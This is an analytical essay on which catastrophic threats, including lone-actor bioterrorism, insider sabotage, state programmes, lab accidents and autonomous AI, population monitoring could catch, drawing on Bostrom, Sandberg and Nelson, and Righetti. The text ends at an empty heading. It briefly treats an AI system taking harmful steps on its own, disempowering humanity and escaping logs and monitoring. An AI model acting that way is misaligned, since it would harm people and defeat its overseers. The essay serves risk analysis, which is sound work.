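# Which catastrophic threats could be caught by monitoring the population

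## What monitoring people would have to see, and how early

Population monitoring means watching the behaviour, communications or purchases of people in general, not only suspects. Governments usually defend it as a tool against crime and terrorism. Some writers on catastrophic risk also argue that if technology one day lets individuals cause mass destruction, only close monitoring of everyone could prevent it. But monitoring people can stop a catastrophe only if somebody does something visible, a watcher can recognise it as a threat, and enough time remains to intervene. A terrorist who spends a year gathering equipment may meet those conditions, but a laboratory worker who infects herself without noticing does not, because she has no plan for a watcher to detect.

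### The vulnerable world and the High-tech Panopticon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed); a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and actors' motives vary widely. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15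 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts such vulnerabilities into types, and watching individuals matters most for the type in which destruction becomes easy. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A state could not remove the ingredients, since they are everywhere, and punishment would not deter people who accept their own ruin. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

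His "High-tech Panopticon" vignette describes what stopping them might take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who persists after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own.

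The vignette also includes close oversight of the officers and privacy protections such as automatic blurring. Bostrom says the details are only illustrative and sketches variants. One would send an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it worth investigating. Another would fit tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", so it would monitor suspects rather than the whole population.

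Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about US$140, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He gives no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale. He expects lower spending on police, courts and prisons to more than offset the cost.

Bostrom presents very effective preventive policing, backed by surveillance, as a requirement for stability in some scenarios, and he states that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. Some readers have nonetheless taken the vignette for a recommendation. *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, in the science magazine Nautilus, said that he sees universal, invasive surveillance as the only defence against global catastrophe. In April 2019 he told the Oxford student newspaper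 Cherwell, for *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the downsides are huge. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks the panopticon idea, but in a discussion of the essay its writer accepts that Bostrom argues "pro tanto", meaning that he gives a reason which other reasons may outweigh.

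Bostrom holds that a general capacity to deal with inventions of this kind would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance, and that this reason for building it grows stronger the more probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the panopticon an extreme solution, to consider only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He also asks whether anyone could design surveillance with strong guarantees of liberty built in. Much of this debate concerns the drawbacks of such a system. Which threats it would catch is a separate question that can be broken into parts.

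### Four tests

Bostrom says that feasibility depends on the specifics of the scenario, such as how long it takes to use the technology destructively, how observable the actions involved are, and whether a watcher can distinguish them from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit. He judges it plausible that a state could stabilise "a considerable chunk" of the easy-destruction cases by using existing technology to the fullest extent, but he does not assess these factors threat by threat. Interception, which means stopping the act after somebody has noticed it and before the harm, needs a separate test because a state can see a plot clearly and still arrive too late to stop it.

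A shopkeeper who burns down his shop for the insurance money shows how the tests interact. In March he raises his cover, in April he moves the best stock to a cousin's garage, and one night in May he fills a can with petrol, empties it over the floor and strikes a match. Each step is a signature, an observable trace that a threat leaves before or during the harm. The lead time, which is the interval between the first observable signature and the point after which nobody can stop the harm, is about two months. Most of that time is of little use to a watcher, because plenty of honest shopkeepers also raise their cover. The first thing he does that no honest shopkeeper does is pour petrol over the floor, and by then less than a minute remains. The insurer, the cousin and the petrol station have each seen only one of his earlier steps.

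Distinguishability is how well a watcher can tell a signature from ordinary, lawful behaviour, and watching everyone requires a very low rate of false alarms. Bostrom imagines that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter and the software catches every one. To stay within that ratio, it may wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. If it judges each person once a day for a year, and its errors are independent, it may err in only about one judgement in 3.6 million. If plotters are a hundred times rarer, the permitted error rate is also a hundred times lower. Human reviewers can clear some of the false alarms, but they work from the same footage that produced them.

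Interception adds delays, because the software must flag the act, an officer must judge it, and someone must reach the place in the time left. The Panopticon's officer may begin by asking the wearer for an explanation, which suits a plot that is still days from completion but could use up the only minutes available in a faster one.

Small weaknesses also compound, because a plot gets through if the system fails any one of the four tests. If the system passes each test for 90 per cent of plots, and the tests are independent, it stops about 66 per cent of plots. To stop 99 per cent, it would have to pass each test about 99.75 per cent of the time. Stopping two-thirds of ordinary crimes would be remarkable, but Bostrom's standard is that no individual or small group should have any realistic chance of carrying out the act. It is hard to see how a lower standard would be enough when a single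 success could kill billions.

He also uses "lead time" to mean the interval between when a vulnerability becomes known and when controls must be working. He says this could be hours or days in an unfavourable case, such as when a blogger explains how anybody could turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. Building the Panopticon would take many years, so he argues that a state would need to have it ready beforehand, perhaps on standby. He concedes that a standby system carries a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Even if the controls were working in time, the state could still fail to stop a particular plot whose own lead time is a few minutes.

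### Five threat pathways

A threat pathway is a route to catastrophe, distinguished by who or what causes the harm and the steps that lead to it. Five pathways leave traces different enough to need separate treatment.

- **Lone-actor biological attack.** A person obtains and releases a dangerous agent without an organisation's direction. The traces may include purchases, online activity and leakage, which is an attacker's disclosure of intent to other people before the attack. Relatives, acquaintances and suppliers may see them before any official does.

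- **Insider sabotage.** A person misuses access that an institution has authorised, for example to a store of pathogens. Much of what the insider does beforehand looks like the job, so colleagues and access records may reveal more than a street camera could. An insider who acts alone still belongs here, because the authorised access determines what others can see.

- **State weapons programme.** A government develops the means of mass destruction with its own staff, sites and budget. These leave large traces, sometimes for years, but the government that would run the population monitoring is also the one with something to hide. Foreign intelligence services and international inspectors are the likelier observers.

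- **Laboratory accident.** Somebody releases an agent unintentionally in the course of lawful work. No hostile intent exists for a watcher to find, and the first signature may be a spill or a sick employee. The lead time may therefore begin only after the exposure.

- **Autonomous AI system.** Software takes the harmful steps itself, without a person directing them. Its traces lie in computer logs, network traffic and the use of data centres, and its operator or a hosting company would see them first. The interval between the first trace and the harm could be short, since software does not have to wait for human hands.

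*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes loss of control, in which an AI system disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests, from misuse, in which malicious or careless people cause harm with AI. A person who consults a chatbot to plan an attack therefore belongs with the lone actors, and monitoring that person may still help. Accidents can result from errors in calculation as well as from careless handling in a laboratory. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that scientists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Cameras would have shown those scientists working competently, with no sign of the error.

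Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that work on AI and pandemics fixes on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a formal model to examine whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. The answer matters for monitoring because cameras on the public are aimed at the many weak actors. Bostrom himself says it is less clear how domestic surveillance could help against powerful states, and he thinks stronger domestic control could just as plausibly make conflict between them worse.

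### Watching people, watching inputs, watching for disease

People use the word "surveillance" for three different activities. One is watching people, as in the Panopticon. Another is chokepoint monitoring, which means tracking a scarce input such as synthetic DNA or computing power. The third is disease surveillance, which means looking for infection in a population through clinics, laboratories, wastewater or air samples.

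Chokepoint monitoring can leave most of the population alone. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals would not own the machines. Chokepoint monitoring also combines readily with population monitoring. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pairs screening of DNA orders with more government spending on intelligence and disruption. Checking purchases counts as population monitoring if a state scans everybody's bank records for odd orders, but as chokepoint monitoring if a supplier checks its own customers, which raises false alarms only among those customers.

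This method works only while the input stays scarce. In Bostrom's scenario, where bombs can be made with glass and a battery, there is no chokepoint to watch, so he turns to watching people. Computing power could also stop being a chokepoint. Barnett and Scher warn that if algorithms keep improving, a growing share of the world's existing hardware will suffice for dangerous AI work. They plan around "breakout time", the time an actor would need to succeed at a prohibited activity once it starts in earnest, and ask how governments could lengthen it. Breakout time is similar to lead time, except that an inspector can use it only once a signature appears, and a covert data centre may be half built by then.

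Disease surveillance starts even later, usually when an agent is already infecting people. Its strength is that it doesn't require inferring anyone's motives, because a sample can reveal an infection whether a terrorist, a careless technician or an animal started it. It offers a chance to contain the outbreak but comes too late to protect the first victims. It does not help against a bomb or a rogue program.

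Bostrom recommends several of these narrower measures as sensible first steps, including better tracking of key materials and equipment, background checks in certain laboratories, and outbreak monitoring. He adds that they protect against only certain scenarios and may not last. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on the threats that these measures would miss but a camera would catch.

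### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can test these systems against a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom has in mind, and he describes even the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificantly small by his standard. The evidence comes from smaller events, and its sources differ by pathway. Researchers reconstruct lone attacks from police and court records, most of which concern guns and bombs. Evidence about insiders comes from the files of the institutions and investigators involved. Secret state programmes often come to light years later, through defectors, archives and inspections. Accident registers depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes, and reports on AI incidents depend heavily on the companies that run the AI systems. Formal models and experiments fill some of the gaps, but they rely on assumptions about how real people would behave.

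*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* describes bioterrorism so far as extremely rare and mostly feeble. It attributes this to technical difficulty, and holds that many people would be willing to attack if the means became widely available. It could equally be that very few people want mass death, or that existing prevention works better than it appears. There have been too few attacks to tell which explanation is right. The answer affects policy, because a camera network would have thousands of people to look for if technical difficulty is what holds them back, but almost nobody if very few people want mass death.

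All of these records also leave out the plots that nobody detected. Suppose that 100 people each begin to plan an attack. The police discover 40 of them, 10 go through with it, and 50 lose heart without anyone noticing. The files then hold 50 plots. The police stopped 80 per cent of those, but only 40 per cent of all the plots that people began. The same bias affects signatures, because a plotter who confided in a friend is likelier to enter the files than one who told nobody and gave up. The records may also understate the effect of monitoring, because they don't count people it discouraged from ever taking a first step. Bostrom similarly remarks that truly successful attempts to suppress scientific secrets would not necessarily show up in the public record. Records of other threats have the same gap, since they omit weapons programmes that stayed hidden, laboratory infections that were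 mistaken for flu and actions by AI systems that no log captured.

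## Models of who causes a catastrophe and where monitoring could stop it

Records of small attacks cannot show who would cause a far larger one, so several researchers have built models. Some models only sort the possibilities, while others put a probability on each stage of an attack so that a reader can change one assumption and see how it affects the result. The researchers disagree on whether most of the danger comes from many weak actors or from a few powerful ones.

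### Bostrom's types and the five pathways

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by what makes devastation likely. Surveillance is central to addressing Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual alone would bring civilisation down. Destruction can be harder to cause and still fit this type if a single incident does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

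A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to use destructive power. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", in which whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's arsenal and escape retaliation. He doubts that domestic surveillance helps with this type. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he notes that the bloodiest wars depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He proposes stronger global governance.

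In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Monitoring individuals in advance is mostly unnecessary, because emissions build up slowly, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment. None of the five pathways belongs to this type.

Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Bostrom calls it the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned people. He gives surveillance no direct role here. He suggests that leaders with such powers might make more foolish decisions of this kind, though he allows that they might make fewer.

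The five pathways fit these types only roughly.

| Pathway | Nearest type | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Lone-actor biological attack | Type-1 | The type applies only once the means are widely available |
| Insider sabotage | Type-1, at an early stage | A small, identifiable group holds the means |
| State weapons programme | Type-2a | The type concerns incentives to use a weapon, and a state may build one without intending to use it |
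| Laboratory accident | Type-0 | The danger of a known pathogen is not hidden |
| Autonomous AI system | Type-2a | The type describes the developers, not the software |

Bostrom describes a scenario close to the insider case, in which a dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment, so that for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then reduce the risk noticeably without monitoring the rest of the population.

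Bostrom counts a catastrophe as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even when coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. A leak of a known pathogen does not strictly fit, because laboratory staff understand the danger and the leak comes from a slip or a faulty seal. If laboratories run such risks for prestige or profit while everyone else bears the consequences, the problem is closer to what Bostrom calls a risk externality, which he would address through governance. Cameras on the public would not help with either kind of leak.

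Bostrom places AI under Type-2a in a note about a race to build machine superintelligence. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks. A watcher could in principle observe people making that decision, but the scenario does not cover software that takes harmful steps after the launch. Bostrom says the Panopticon could bypass encryption because it would record everything that people type and everything on their screens. This recording could miss a program running unattended in a data centre, where nobody is typing and there may be no screen.

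### Why the likeliest perpetrator is powerful

Sandberg and Nelson model how likely different actors are to bring about a biological attack or other release, which Bostrom's types do not indicate. In their model, an actor must complete all of N independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power, roughly its resources, along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that stays near zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

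If s(x) is the chance that an actor of power x passes one step, and all steps are equally hard, then:

Chance of completing the chain = s(x)^N

Number of successful actors at power x ∝ x^(−α) × s(x)^N

The term x^(−α) is the power law, and a larger α means that the number of actors falls faster as their power rises. Weak actors are numerous, but the exponent N makes the other term much smaller for them.

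To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any given step, a hundred powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and all of them try.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |

The likely culprit is one of the hundred powerful actors if there are five or more steps, even though weak actors outnumber them 10,000 to one, and one of the million weak actors if there are four or fewer. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general result. If an event occurs, they expect the perpetrator to be powerful, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

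The equations produce this shift even without a sharp division between weak and strong actors. Suppose α = 2 and an actor of power x passes each step with probability s(x) = x²/(x² + d²), where d is the power at which the chance is even. These choices are illustrative and are not Sandberg and Nelson's. With N steps, the most common power among successful actors is then d × √(N − 1), which is 3d for ten steps and 2d for five. With a single step, the weakest actors are the most common among those who succeed.

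When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on actors, which changes what a defender should protect. Suppose an amateur has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four steps and one chance in 100,000 at the fifth. A tool that makes one of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while a tool that raises the chance at the hard step to one in 100 multiplies it by a thousand. A government that monitors people would therefore need to know which step still stops most amateurs, and whether anything is about to make it easy.

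According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors pose little threat individually but make up most of the danger as a class, although one very difficult step might invalidate this conclusion. In their own abstract, however, Sandberg and Nelson expect a powerful perpetrator, with the danger shifting to weak actors when technology removes steps. Montague's summary therefore implies that their analysis already supports monitoring the public, when it begins to do so only once those steps are gone.

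The model's measure of power covers only what an actor could do, and a capable government may have no wish to start a pandemic. Estimating the danger from any group also requires estimating how many of its members would try to cause a catastrophe.

### Righetti's estimate for lone actors

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual risk that a "lone wolf" starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti defines a lone wolf as an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

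His model multiplies six parameters:

- **A**, the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment.
- **L**, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory without interference from the police.
- **O**, the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside such a laboratory.
- **R**, the share who would actually try in a given year, which he takes to mean at least a month of effort.
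- **E**, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 per cent.
- **D**, the deaths if it does, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths.

Righetti defines O inconsistently. In his summary table it is the share who "would still be caught or stopped", so a high value would mean less risk. In the body of the report it is the rate of success at passing supplier screening, setting up a laboratory, dispersing the agent and avoiding detection by the police. He applies a rate of 65 per cent there to the 33,000 biologists who could succeed in the laboratory, and gets 22,000 who could succeed overall. O is therefore a success rate, and better monitoring would lower it. Its value for people without a doctorate is also inconsistent, at 26 per cent in the detailed table,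 33 per cent in the summary and 50 per cent in the text.

He estimates a current risk of 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He then assumes that AI systems cross two thresholds. They cross the first if a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They cross the second if they help people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. The estimated risk then rises to about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards. The thresholds are hypothetical, and measuring how much AI helps would require experiments with novices.

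The table shows what changes for each group. The shares in the last column come from multiplying Righetti's central values, using the detailed table's figures for O.

| Group | People worldwide | Laboratory success, now → with AI | Attempts per million people a year, now → with AI | Approximate share of attack risk, now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 75% → 20% |
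| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 20% → 60% |
| Others with enough money | 200 million | 0.05–0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 5% → 20% |

On the current figures, about three-quarters of the lone-actor risk comes from 150,000 specialists, so a government could concentrate on laboratories and professional networks and would have little reason to film everybody else. With the assumed AI help, about four-fifths of the risk comes from 220 million other people, and a watchlist of biologists would miss most of it.

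Finding the plotters among those people would be very hard. If the current attempt rates Righetti gives applied to everyone in the three groups, including those who would fail in the laboratory, between two and three people a year would make a serious attempt, or about one in 80 million. To keep within Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people for every plotter, a monitoring system could wrongly accuse at most about 260 people a year worldwide.

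In the model, monitoring would mainly lower O. Righetti's summary table uses the same O with and without AI, even though one of his thresholds concerns planning. The whole increase in risk therefore comes from laboratory success and more frequent attempts. To bring the AI-assisted risk back to its current level, monitoring would have to stop about six of every seven people who would otherwise get through. This would cut O from 65 to about 9 per cent for the biologists, and from 26 to about 4 per cent for everyone else.

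Monitoring would also have to cover almost the whole world. Righetti multiplies American figures by 3.5 or 4 to get his world totals, so only about 25% to 29% of the people he counts live in the United States. Bostrom argues that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack adequate controls on its citizens.

Righetti rates the evidence for A and D as high, but for L, R and E as low. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting, reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent now and 0.6 per cent with AI. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the reviewers had the same thin evidence to work from. Righetti uses ricin, a poison, to illustrate how much public records may miss. They show about eight incidents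 in the United States this century, while some specialists he spoke to believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts to make viruses are hidden to the same degree, R could be more than 30 times too low.

The scale is also much smaller than Bostrom's. Righetti's upper estimate for deaths in one epidemic is 10 million, less than 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion that Bostrom's definition of devastation requires. The model concerns a terrible event that might happen within decades and does not estimate the probability that civilisation will collapse.

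### Do lone actors deserve the attention?

Hersman and Nelson, whom Mauroni quotes criticising the "lone wolf" focus, welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but call the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Nelson also co-authored the risk-chain model, whose main result supports this concern. As long as an attack requires many difficult steps, organisations with money, staff and time are the most able to complete them.

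*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues the opposite, that most of the risk comes from relatively poorly resourced actors because AI could make biological weapons far more accessible.

Righetti also focuses on lone actors, but he doesn't claim that they pose the largest threat. He chose them partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He says that state programmes and better-resourced groups need separate analysis, and that his 1 per cent estimate might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI systems. Treating it as the whole risk would be the mistake that Hersman and Nelson warn about.

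The best reason to take lone actors seriously, despite their weakness, is their motive. A contagious disease also kills the attacker's own side, and Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Someone with no allies may care less about this. But Righetti also cites research finding that lone actors typically choose simpler plots, and the people most willing to start an epidemic may seldom have the patience to do it.

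The two camps are partly describing different times. The risk-chain model supports Hersman and Nelson while the chain has many difficult steps, and the other side once technology has removed them. On present evidence, the case for giving states and organised groups more attention seems stronger, because the shift towards amateurs depends on AI help that Righetti assumes. A government could reasonably prepare for that shift, but the shift would be a poor reason to neglect actors who can already complete the difficult steps.

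### Preparation time

Shortening the chain also reduces the time in which anyone could notice a plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watcher has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a plot in any month, and that the months are independent. The chance of noticing it at least once in n months is then 1 − 0.9^n, which is 72 per cent for a plot that takes 12 months to prepare and 27 per cent for one that takes three. To have a 72 per cent chance of noticing the three-month plot, the watcher would need a monthly chance of about 34 per cent.

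Righetti's material suggests that AI would lead to more successes from short plots. In a survey he uses, the median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of making the virus after three months of effort, 3.5 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after a year. After allowing for the many who would give up long before a year, he finds that about 85 per cent of the expected successes come from people who persist for at least six months, and 63 per cent from those who persist for at least a year. Monitoring would therefore usually have at least six months to detect an unaided novice who succeeds. Righetti concludes that for AI to raise the overall success rate by much, it would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months. Monitoring with a 10 per cent chance of detecting a plot each month would usually miss plots that short. Records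 of how long real plots took to plan could test these assumptions.

The simple formula probably overstates the chance of detection. It treats every month of preparation as equally suspicious, but the early months may consist of reading and ordinary purchases. If only the last three months of a year-long plot look unusual, the chance of notice is 27 per cent, the same as for the short plot. Plotters also differ in how likely they are to be noticed. Suppose half of them have a 20 per cent chance of exposure each month and the other half have none. The average is still 10 per cent a month, but over 12 months the watcher notices only 47 per cent of plots, because the second half are never noticed, however long they prepare.

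### The mix of threats

A government deciding whether to monitor everyone would want to know how much of the total risk it would remove. A simple estimate adds up the pathways:

Risk removed = sum over pathways of (share of total risk × chance of catching the threat in time)

All the numbers in the table are invented. Lone actors account for 20 per cent of the risk in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, where the other shares are halved. The chance of catching each threat is the same in both cases.

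| Pathway | Chance caught in time | Share, case 1 | Removed, case 1 | Share, case 2 | Removed, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 50% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Insider | 20% | 15% | 3% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| State programme | 0% | 35% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Laboratory accident | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Autonomous AI | 10% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **14%** | **100%** | **32%** |

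The same monitoring system removes 14 per cent of the risk in one case and 32 per cent in the other. Two people who agree on what the system can do could therefore disagree on whether to build it, because they have different views of who is dangerous.

The larger percentage can be misleading, however. If lone actors account for a larger share of the risk because they have become more dangerous while other threats stay the same, the total risk has also grown. If the total starts at 100 units, 20 of them from lone actors, monitoring removes 14 and leaves 86. For lone actors to reach 60 per cent of the total, their risk must grow to 120 units, which doubles the total to 200. Monitoring then removes 64 units and leaves 136, so more risk remains than before even though monitoring prevents more.

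Shorter preparation could cancel even that gain. Suppose the technology that raises the lone actor's share to 60 per cent also cuts preparation from 12 months to three, and the chance of catching the plot in time falls in the same proportion as the chance of noticing it. The chance of catching it in time then falls from the table's 50 per cent to about 19 per cent, and the total removed drops from 32 to about 13 per cent. A forecast that amateurs will become the main threat therefore supports population monitoring only if their plots remain slow enough to catch.

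The sum also assumes that stopping half the plots removes half the risk. This is nearly true when successful attacks are rare. If the expected number of successes in some period is 0.01, the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent, and stopping half the plots cuts it to about 0.5 per cent. If the expected number is 10, stopping half only lowers the chance from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent.

Bostrom similarly thinks that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction, would lower the expected Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving their number makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That interval covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10 per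 cent of a range spanning three to six orders. Catching a random half of the plotters would have much the same effect. Moderately good monitoring is therefore most useful while mass destruction is still difficult. It is least useful once mass destruction becomes easy, which is the situation for which Bostrom imagined the Panopticon.

### Could surveillance create attackers?

All these calculations hold the number of would-be attackers fixed, but expanded surveillance may radicalise some of the people it covers. Someone who already regards the state as an enemy could see a compulsory camera as proof, and a false accusation could embitter a harmless person. Bostrom accepts in a note that either of his remedies, stronger policing or global governance, could in theory make civilisation more vulnerable, but he does not discuss radicalisation there.

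In Righetti's terms, monitoring would lower O but raise R. If it catches a fraction c of plots, it does more harm than good once the number of plots grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − c). At the 72 per cent detection rate for the year-long plot, attempts would have to rise to about 3.5 times their original number before monitoring became counterproductive. At the 27 per cent rate for the three-month plot, a 37 per cent increase would be enough.

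None of these models estimates how many people surveillance would radicalise, but Righetti shows that motives can change quickly. He cites figures in which jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and he warns that publicity could inspire imitators. He also notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have increased interest in biological weapons within al-Qaeda or Islamic State, so even a pandemic does not necessarily lead to more plots.

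Defenders of monitoring can reply that it may also deter some attempts. Deterrence fails with the apocalyptic residual by definition, but it could work on someone who is undecided or wants to survive. They can also point out that most people embittered by surveillance would not know how to make a virus. On Righetti's current figures, no more than one in a thousand people outside the two trained groups could succeed in a laboratory, so recruits from the general public would add little to the risk. With the AI help he assumes, their success rate rises at least tenfold, which weakens this reply.

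## Records of lone attackers and small groups before they acted

The models had to assume how often somebody notices a plotter and how many months the plotter takes to prepare. Researchers have tried to measure both from the records of past attackers, most of whom used guns or bombs. In the FBI's study of American lone offenders, two-thirds used firearms, and 69 per cent of those bought them legally, according to Security Management's *FBI's Lone Offender Terrorism Report*. Someone who buys a gun in a shop and drives to a target is much harder to spot than someone who builds a laboratory at home. The statistics are therefore a better guide to how violent loners behave around other people than to what a biological plot would look like, for which there are only a few case histories.

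### How much other people knew

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined the backgrounds and behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. It found no uniform profile, and few of the attacks were sudden or impulsive. Before most attacks, other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019), a presentation that drew on several collections of cases, reported that in 86.5 per cent of cases others knew of the person's grievances, extreme ideology and desire to hurt people.

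In the FBI's study of lone offenders, the share of cases in which at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation was far lower, at a quarter. Yet 83 per cent of the offenders had earlier been hostile or aggressive, and 96 per cent had produced writing or videos for other people to see, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). The FBI's behavioural analysts reviewed 52 attacks between 1972 and 2015, comparing the offenders' families, social networks, planning and what bystanders observed, according to the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* summary. To be included, offenders had to have radicalised mostly in the United States and attacked there, the homeland-security news site HSToday reports.

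Righetti cites three further studies, by Hamm and Spaaij, Schuurman and colleagues, and Ellis and colleagues, with leakage rates from 21 to 76 per cent. The Israeli institute JISS (2025) repeats a finding that family or friends were aware of the attacker's plans in 64 per cent of cases. These figures are easier to interpret when they are ordered by how much the other person knew.

| What somebody else knew | Share of cases | Who reports it |
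|---|---|---|
| Grievances, ideology and desire to hurt others | 86.5% | Gill |
| Leakage of any kind | 76% | Hamm and Spaaij |
| "Plans", known to family or friends | 64% | JISS |
| Specific intentions | 26% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Planning or preparation | 25% | FBI |
| Some details of the planned attack | 21% | Ellis and colleagues |

Most lone attackers let somebody see their anger and extreme views, but only about one in four lets somebody see the plot. The 64 per cent figure doesn't fit this pattern well, probably because it counts people who had heard a general threat as well as those who knew of an actual plan. Righetti observes that much of this research seems to reuse the cases Gill and colleagues collected, so two papers may agree only because they drew on the same newspaper reports.

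Someone who knows about a plot still has to report it, and the authorities have to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of plotters reveal their preparations, half of the people they tell go to the police, and the police respond effectively half the time. That would stop about 6 per cent of plots. Software that monitored everything people said and wrote would remove the need for a willing informant, which is one of the better arguments for population monitoring. It would not make the police respond more effectively, and it would miss plotters who never speak or write about their preparations.

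### Who hears it

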